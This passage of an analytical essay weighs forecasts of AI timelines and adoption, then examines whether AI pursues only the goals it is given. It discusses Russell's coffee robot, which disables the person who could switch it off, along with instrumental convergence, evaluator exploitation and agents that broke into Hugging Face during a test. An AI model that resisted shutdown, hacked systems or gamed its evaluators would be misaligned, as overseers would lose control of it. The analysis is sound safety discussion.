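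Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when machines take over a task, its price will fall and people will move to work that machines can't yet do, some of which may not exist today. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters published in Asterisk, they say that people will outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years. That is a claim about capabilities as well as adoption, so their thesis depends more on AI progress than their guide suggests.

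### What economists have estimated

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize later that year, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.66% in total over ten years. He calculated this influential estimate, published in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by multiplying three numbers: the share of work in the US economy that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of that work that companies would find profitable to automate within ten years (about 23%), and the resulting cut in the cost of those tasks (about 14%).

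Acemoglu's method is reasonable for small changes, but his answer depends on what AI could do in 2023. If AI could affect 40% of the work, companies automated half of that and costs fell by 30%, the same multiplication would give 6%, about nine times his estimate. The agents of 2026 make his figures for the share of work affected and the cost savings look too low, at least for software. He also left out the possibility that AI speeds up science, the source of the largest predicted gains.

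A 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed about 70 economists, 50 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 40 superforecasters and 400 members of the public on a wider range of outcomes. The typical economist expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, slightly faster than official forecasts. If AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the typical economist still expected growth of no more than about 4% a year, but also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to about 55% by 2050.

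At 4% growth an economy doubles in about 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. That would be a boom, but it has precedents in the decades after the Second World War. These economists therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that very capable AI need not cause explosive growth. Their expertise is relevant because they study how technologies spread. But no economist has data on an economy where machines can do most human work, and models based on past technologies may not capture how it would differ.

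### How fast AI is spreading

Revenue is the strongest evidence of fast adoption. The leading AI companies' combined revenue slightly more than quadrupled in 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, in mid-2028.

The number of users is less informative. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, and many AI users only used it occasionally. The same study estimated that people used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Each hour of use therefore saved about a quarter of an hour. If that rate held, even using AI for 40% of working hours would raise productivity by only about 10%.

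Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires them to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically, which greatly increased the use of reasoning without requiring users to learn anything. This suggests that better products can sometimes remove a delay in diffusion quickly.

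Revenue is partial evidence against the objection about occasional users, since people who rarely use a product seldom pay much for it. These growth rates make it hard to conclude, as the pair suggested in 2025, that AI may be spreading more slowly than personal computers did. But spending can grow quickly while organisations hardly change. A company that buys AI for all its programmers has adopted it, but may still plan, approve and sell its software as before.

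Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In surveys by the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The surveys count a firm as a user even if it uses AI for only one minor task, so the share is weak evidence of how much firms have changed.

Survey results among professionals also vary widely depending on the question. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Neither survey shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI advice.

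Evidence on jobs is similarly mixed. Since March 2025, companies announcing mass layoffs in New York State have had to declare whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, and that company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI's effects, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

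However, Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research that AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, which doesn't show up in layoff notices. Axios reported in November 2026, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers behind the figure attribute the gap to people who were never hired and name AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates or earlier overhiring could also explain some of it. If AI is the main cause, it is already affecting employment faster than the New York figures suggest.

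### Whether AI can do the work of adoption

Critics object that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help people adopt it. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, hire technicians and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type a question. The AI Futures Project argues that language models fit easily into existing work because people can consult them much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. If future systems can learn an organisation's habits as a new employee does, they could also write the procedures, connect the software and train the staff.

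The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *AI is not a normal technology* that he has heard no explanation of why AI couldn't do any particular thing that people do, including managing other AI systems. He argues that developers could pay people to record themselves doing whatever work AI still can't do, then train the next model on the recordings. This is a good reply to the claim that particular tasks are permanently safe from automation. But recordings may not show why an experienced manager made a decision, or whether it was the right one, and AI is still weakest at work of this kind.

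The two sides explain the slow development of self-driving cars differently. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades it took to the need to improve safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and concludes that the real problem was how inefficiently AI learned. On this view, the delay would shrink if AI learned as efficiently as people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough could achieve this in every field. Language models can already learn a limited range of tasks from a few examples in their context.

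The pair also reply that many delays have nothing to do with how much work adoption takes. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. Modernising it requires institutions to coordinate, and a better AI model doesn't give anyone the authority to make them do so. Researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see whether patients recover.

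This reply works for heavily regulated fields such as medicine and aviation, but less well for software, advertising or consulting, where a new company could organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. The industry could then change without the older firms reorganising. If AI agents get much better over the next few years and no such companies overtake established ones, that would be good evidence that adoption takes decades.

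### Adopters who move faster than the average firm

The *AI 2027* forecasters make a more basic objection, that their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hardly on adoption by ordinary firms. AI companies use their own models immediately, know how to get the most out of them and face little regulation. If AI automates AI research, the most important change could happen inside a few companies while most offices carry on as usual. A resulting superintelligence might then help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by persuading officials to simplify bureaucratic rules.

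Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design can't remove obstacles outside it. They also doubt that self-improvement is close. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. But in a footnote to their guide, the pair concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. The disagreement is therefore about what a system produced by recursive self-improvement could do.

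Governments and armies may also move quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Signing a contract is an early step and does not count as diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms. But their essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it gives little reason to expect slow adoption there.

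Dangerous uses of AI also don't have to wait for the average firm to adopt it. Productivity statistics depend on what millions of organisations do, but one attacker is enough for a cyberattack. The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of studying the most cautious adopters when the boldest determine the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025. The company briefly took Grok down, and millions of people kept using it after it returned.

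The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later are a more serious example. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but those agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had decided to adopt anything. Giving an agent tools and a route to the internet could count as deployment, but deployment in that sense can happen within hours of a model's completion. Slow diffusion is therefore a poor reason to expect dangers to appear gradually, though it is a good reason to expect gradual economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor's case that institutions can contain such dangers rests mainly on other arguments.

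### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters set out the views they shared. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top human experts, and do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected AI to be a normal technology until roughly that point. Until then, they expected people to move to other tasks when AI automated one, and companies to hand over work gradually as they came to trust the systems.

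They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. By definition, it would also be better than people at adapting to new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived that soon, but they don't expect this, because they think developers can't build it in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, so slow adoption would also slow AI development. The forecasters expect automated research to remove most of the need for this experience.

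Some of their shared predictions can already be checked. They thought AI might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6.2 has since mastered with the help of OpenAI's tools. They also thought that in early 2029 AI systems probably still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction failed more than two years before that date, when agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is too early to check their prediction that even in 2029 AI might not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Asterisk reports that the forecasters expected such flaws to disappear within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

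## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets expect

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters are a few people with well-known positions. Surveys and forecasting panels show what larger groups expect, and bond prices give some idea of what investors expect. Typical answers for when AI will match or surpass people range from about 2030 to 2116, so almost anyone can find a survey that supports their view.

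### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Each researcher gave three pairs, each a year and a probability, for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

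The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance that by 2027 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller, randomly chosen group instead forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, giving a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The table compares these dates with those from earlier rounds, including the first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes.

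| Round | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the last two rounds. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the original two held similar opinions to the rest. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Dates a few years away have less room to move, but researchers also seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would learn to do next.

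AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran a fourth round in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Respondents in 2023 had also thought mathematics would be unusually hard to automate. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs.

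The researchers seriously misjudged which kinds of work are hard for AI. This suggests that their overall dates are too late, but not that they are 28 years too late, because other kinds of work may be harder for AI than the researchers expected.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations surprised Grace and colleagues, because jobs consist largely of tasks. They don't know what causes it. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

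In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. The word "occupations" may have made respondents think of physical work, or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second mistake is easy to make, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, when they write that the later date requires "economic deployment".

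Forecast dates also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would be 50% likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines surpassing people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

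The raw answers show the inconsistency more directly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median researcher who named a year put even odds at 20 years away, but the median researcher who gave a probability for the next 20 years said 30%.

Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining two questions that people seem to have understood differently stops writers from choosing whichever date they prefer, though it doesn't reveal the true one. He found that writers had reported the earlier date far more often. In his analysis, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

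### Who responds

About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part in 2023. If people who expected powerful AI soon were more likely to respond, the survey's forecast dates would be too early. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this bias is small. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, the team offered payment to attract people with no special interest in it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

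One bias that the team could measure makes the dates slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore didn't dominate the sample, which reduces the concern about bias. But most of the forecasts came from people who knew a lot about AI research and had spent little time on this question. The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

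### A survey about methods

Sceptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is evidence about a method and doesn't imply a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea might expect that idea in 2027 or in 2127. Patel, for example, thinks current models lack an essential ability, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were still new, so some respondents may have been thinking only of larger versions of older models.

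### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best recent survey evidence for long timelines comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 339 experts, who include AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

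Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
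- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not count if it was still worse than a good psychotherapist.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

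The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the other probabilities by 0.8 accounts for this and lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 40%.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, it passes 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines group medians from two questions, and the median answers may not come from the same people. The superforecasters' overall chance is 40% by 2047, so their 50% date must also be later than their published median.

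These figures support the view that AGI is probably decades away, but a one in five chance of it arriving by 2039 is far too high for a government to safely ignore.

The experts thought AI might transform society without meeting the definition of AGI. They placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The combined 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's is well above their 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though the comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

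### Testing the panel's shorter forecasts

The same wave included forecasts that people could check sooner. When it began, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the wave began and three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already covered most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year.

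The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. The horizon would have reached eight hours in October 2026 at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, and would reach it around February 2027 at the older rate of one every seven months. The rough estimate of seven hours for November, based on GPT-5's gap between the two horizons, is consistent with these dates.

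The panel's revenue forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

These misses are a reason to move the AGI date somewhat earlier, especially since the panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. They don't show that the date is wrong by a similar factor, because software is one of AI's strongest fields and the panel's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. The next wave, in May and June, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and didn't update the date (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

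### Criticism of the three-scenario question

Critics have objected to a question in the panel's first wave that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, book a family's week-long holiday from a few prompts and produce a song as good as a major record label's. A panellist who expected much less had no option that matched her view, and the label "slow" may have suggested that this much progress was almost guaranteed. A researcher at the institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

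The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported the answers. It first presented the average expert's figures, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the chances of each scenario, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after the blogger titotal and others pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

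The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The answer still depends partly on how strict they will be, since a panel that kept finding faults in a very capable system could delay the date by years.

Short summaries of the panel's views can mislead in other ways. In an earlier wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years before the median expert did. The institute's blog post called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works, and thought such a win would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in playing down an AI win, but its quotations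 from the panel's full report support its objection.

### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and update it at any time. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the site's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Grace and colleagues give slightly different figures, 2039 for 2023 and 2031 for 2025, which also show the date getting earlier.

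To count, a single system has to pass a long Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on exams and programming problems. The date is hard to compare with the panel's because a system could meet all these conditions and still be unable to do most office jobs, while one that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot.

The Metaculus median moved by 22 years in three and a half years. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests the crowd was reacting too slowly, though a run of surprising news would have the same effect. The 2025 figures predate AI's mathematical results of 2026, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to those results.

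### What bond yields imply

Talk about AGI costs nothing, but investors lose money if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who fear that they won't be alive in 2040 also have less reason to save. A standard model of saving gives:

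real interest rate = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *h*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. Transformative AI should raise the rate whether it leads to a boom or a catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

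*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the same argument more forcefully. It calls the one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But someone who lends for one year has little reason to care what happens in 2043. The 30-year rate, then 1.6%, is more relevant.

Even the 30-year rate is less informative than it seems. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, nobody expects extinction, and consumption normally grows by 2% a year. Suppose also that investors think AI might raise growth to 10% a year, starting ten years from now. The table shows the resulting yield on a 30-year bond.

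| Chance investors give to the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of the boom raises the yield by only 0.6 percentage points. A bond's payment is worth most to investors in futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures largely determine its price. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide an effect of this size. The actual yield in 2023 was below what this simple model predicts even without AI, so the model is a poor guide to exact levels.

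Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors didn't confidently expect explosive growth within about ten years, but only weak evidence against a 10% or 20% chance of it. The panel's experts give AGI by 2039 roughly that chance.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, which would be an odd response to a better AI model. Investors may instead have expected AI's profits to go to a few people while others lost work and saved more. The standard model leaves out this possibility because it assumes one typical consumer.

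*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the test to open models, which anyone can download, and found that yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases. It compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates to check whether they could be due to chance. There were few major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. These studies suggest that investors react to AI, but not that they expect advanced AI by a particular date.

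### Anthropic's staff and the public

In October 2026 Anthropic published surveys of its staff and of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so the surveys don't show how confident anyone was.

The groups differed even more about their own work. Over half of the Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of this gap reflects the different jobs they do. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, while many American workers cook, drive or look after patients, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

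Anthropic's staff also use more capable models and know more about how to get results from them. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said a task took a quarter of the usual time or less. But people who expect AI to become powerful are more likely to join Anthropic, and staff benefit financially if investors share that expectation. The surveys can't separate the effect of better information from these influences.

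In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was similar. The groups disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become.

### Why the answers differ by decades

The table compares forecasts of the date by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The forecasts in the first row come from people who chose to take part in a survey about AI progress in 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

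| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a forecasting survey | 2025 | Better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | mid-2029 |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | One system that passes several tests, including a robotic one | 2033 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
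| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Better than nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation | about 2057 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Able to carry out every occupation | 2116 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread. The researchers' questions include physical work, so they should produce later dates than questions about cognitive tasks. Some forecasts have no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly.

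The date of a survey also matters, as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 shows. The respondents behind the 2047 estimate had not yet seen a model trained to reason at length.

Neither explanation accounts for the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel. Their dates are about 28 years apart, although they made their forecasts within weeks of each other and used similarly demanding definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often disagree in this way.

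Selection is probably a large part of the reason. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers in the first row as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who worry about AI safety. The panel's organisers chose experts from many fields, including people who study economies and governments as well as AI. Either kind of group can skew a forecast. People who spend their careers on AI risk may have joined the field because they expected powerful AI soon, while an economist who rarely uses the latest models may not know what they can do.

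Forecasting skill seems to matter less here. The panel's superforecasters and experts gave dates only three years apart, but superforecasters often start from what experts think, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The forecasts reflect the disagreement over whether automated AI research would soon produce AI that is good at everything else. The panel's experts give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, so they must doubt that it would, that automated AI research will begin in the next few years, or both.

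Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon long timelines. One of their examples is AI that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from about one week in November 2026, it will reach two weeks in March 2027 and a month that summer. Another example is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own estimate for its research and development in August was 26%, about half that level.

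## The argument that AI has only the goals it is given

A person can expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027 and still expect people to stay in charge of it. The usual reason is that machines have no desires of their own and pursue only the goals people give them. This argument assumes that a machine has no drive to dominate or survive unless someone builds one in, and that developers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend. If the second assumption is false, a machine with no ambition of its own could still end up with a harmful goal by accident.

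### Intelligence and ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the first premise in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he argues that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. In people, he says, it comes with an urge to beat rivals and hoard resources because human brains evolved through competition. Engineers could just as easily build something like the shmoos of an old American comic strip, clever creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

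LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador used evidence from animals to make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

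These examples are good evidence that a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. They are weaker evidence that it can be intelligent without wanting to survive, since orangutans and elephants both protect themselves. For that claim, LeCun and Zador rely on the fact that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something like natural selection could still happen. Companies copy the systems that do best in the market, and he expects this competition to favour systems that protect and spread themselves. A philosophy paper, *The Selfish Machine*, replies that the process looks more like dog breeding, because developers choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. But it accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become selfish in the way Hendrycks fears.

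### Goals that lead to other goals

The main objection to the first premise is that a machine can have a reason to survive without having a survival instinct. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to its goal, because all of these make success more likely. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues only because it helps achieve another. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but they disagree about what a very intelligent system would do to achieve an ordinary one.

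Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the point simply in an online argument with LeCun and Zador about their article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell imagines a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

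If the person has a probability *p* of switching the robot off, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* when it leaves the person alone, and always succeeds when it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan even if *p* is one in a million, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or fear of death.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun replied that only a fool would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, just as only a fool would build a car without brakes. It is easy to add both replies to Russell's model. Let *q* be the chance that attacking the person makes the robot fail, and let *c* be the penalty for the attack in the robot's objective, as a fraction of the coffee's value. Leaving the person alone is still worth 1 − *p*, but pressing the button is now worth 1 − *q* − *c*. The robot presses it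 only if:

*p* > *q* + *c*

Zador's reply concerns *q*, which is large for a weak robot surrounded by people who can fight back. A far more capable machine might face almost no risk, so people's safety would depend on *c*. LeCun is right that developers can include such a penalty, but it has to cover every harmful way of making success more likely. A robot penalised for hurting the person but not for locking the door will lock the door. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

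LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good reason to give machines tasks that end. But companies also want AI for jobs that don't end, such as increasing revenue or keeping a website online.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the harm this did, and that this showed people can correct a bad objective. Russell answered that competent engineers had nevertheless given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both points are fair, but Facebook's algorithm could not resist the correction, so the episode is weak evidence about systems that understand what their operators plan to change.

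Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute came down to whether developers can solve the alignment problem and how much risk is acceptable. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not.

### Building limits into the objective

LeCun doesn't rely on machines being harmless by default. In an interview with Wired, reposted by AIPressRoom, he said that giving AI systems drives is "the only way to make them controllable and safe". He calls his proposal objective-driven AI. The system considers a possible plan *a*, uses a model of the world to predict the result, and scores that result. It then carries out the plan with the lowest total cost:

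total cost = *T*(*a*) + *G*₁(*a*) + *G*₂(*a*) + …

Here *T* measures how far the plan falls short of completing the task, and each *G* is a guardrail, a cost for breaking a limit such as "do not injure people". LeCun (2024) prefers this design to fine-tuning. A cleverly worded request can sometimes get around a language model's fine-tuning, but a system that acts only by minimising the total cost can't skip the guardrails.

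The design has the advantage of making a system's aims much more explicit. But a guardrail against injury works only if the system predicts injuries correctly and "injury" means the same in the formula as to people. LeCun expects part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers can teach the machine to behave. Bengio warned him that learned evaluators tend to be biased. A system that works hard to score well with a fixed evaluator may exploit the evaluator's errors instead of doing what the evaluator was meant to encourage. LeCun acknowledged in the Wired interview that nobody had yet demonstrated the architecture. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 were language models. His confidence about future designs therefore tells us little about the systems companies are selling now.

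Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.1 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the robot off, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.7 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its own judgement is right, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

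### From useful power to dangerous power

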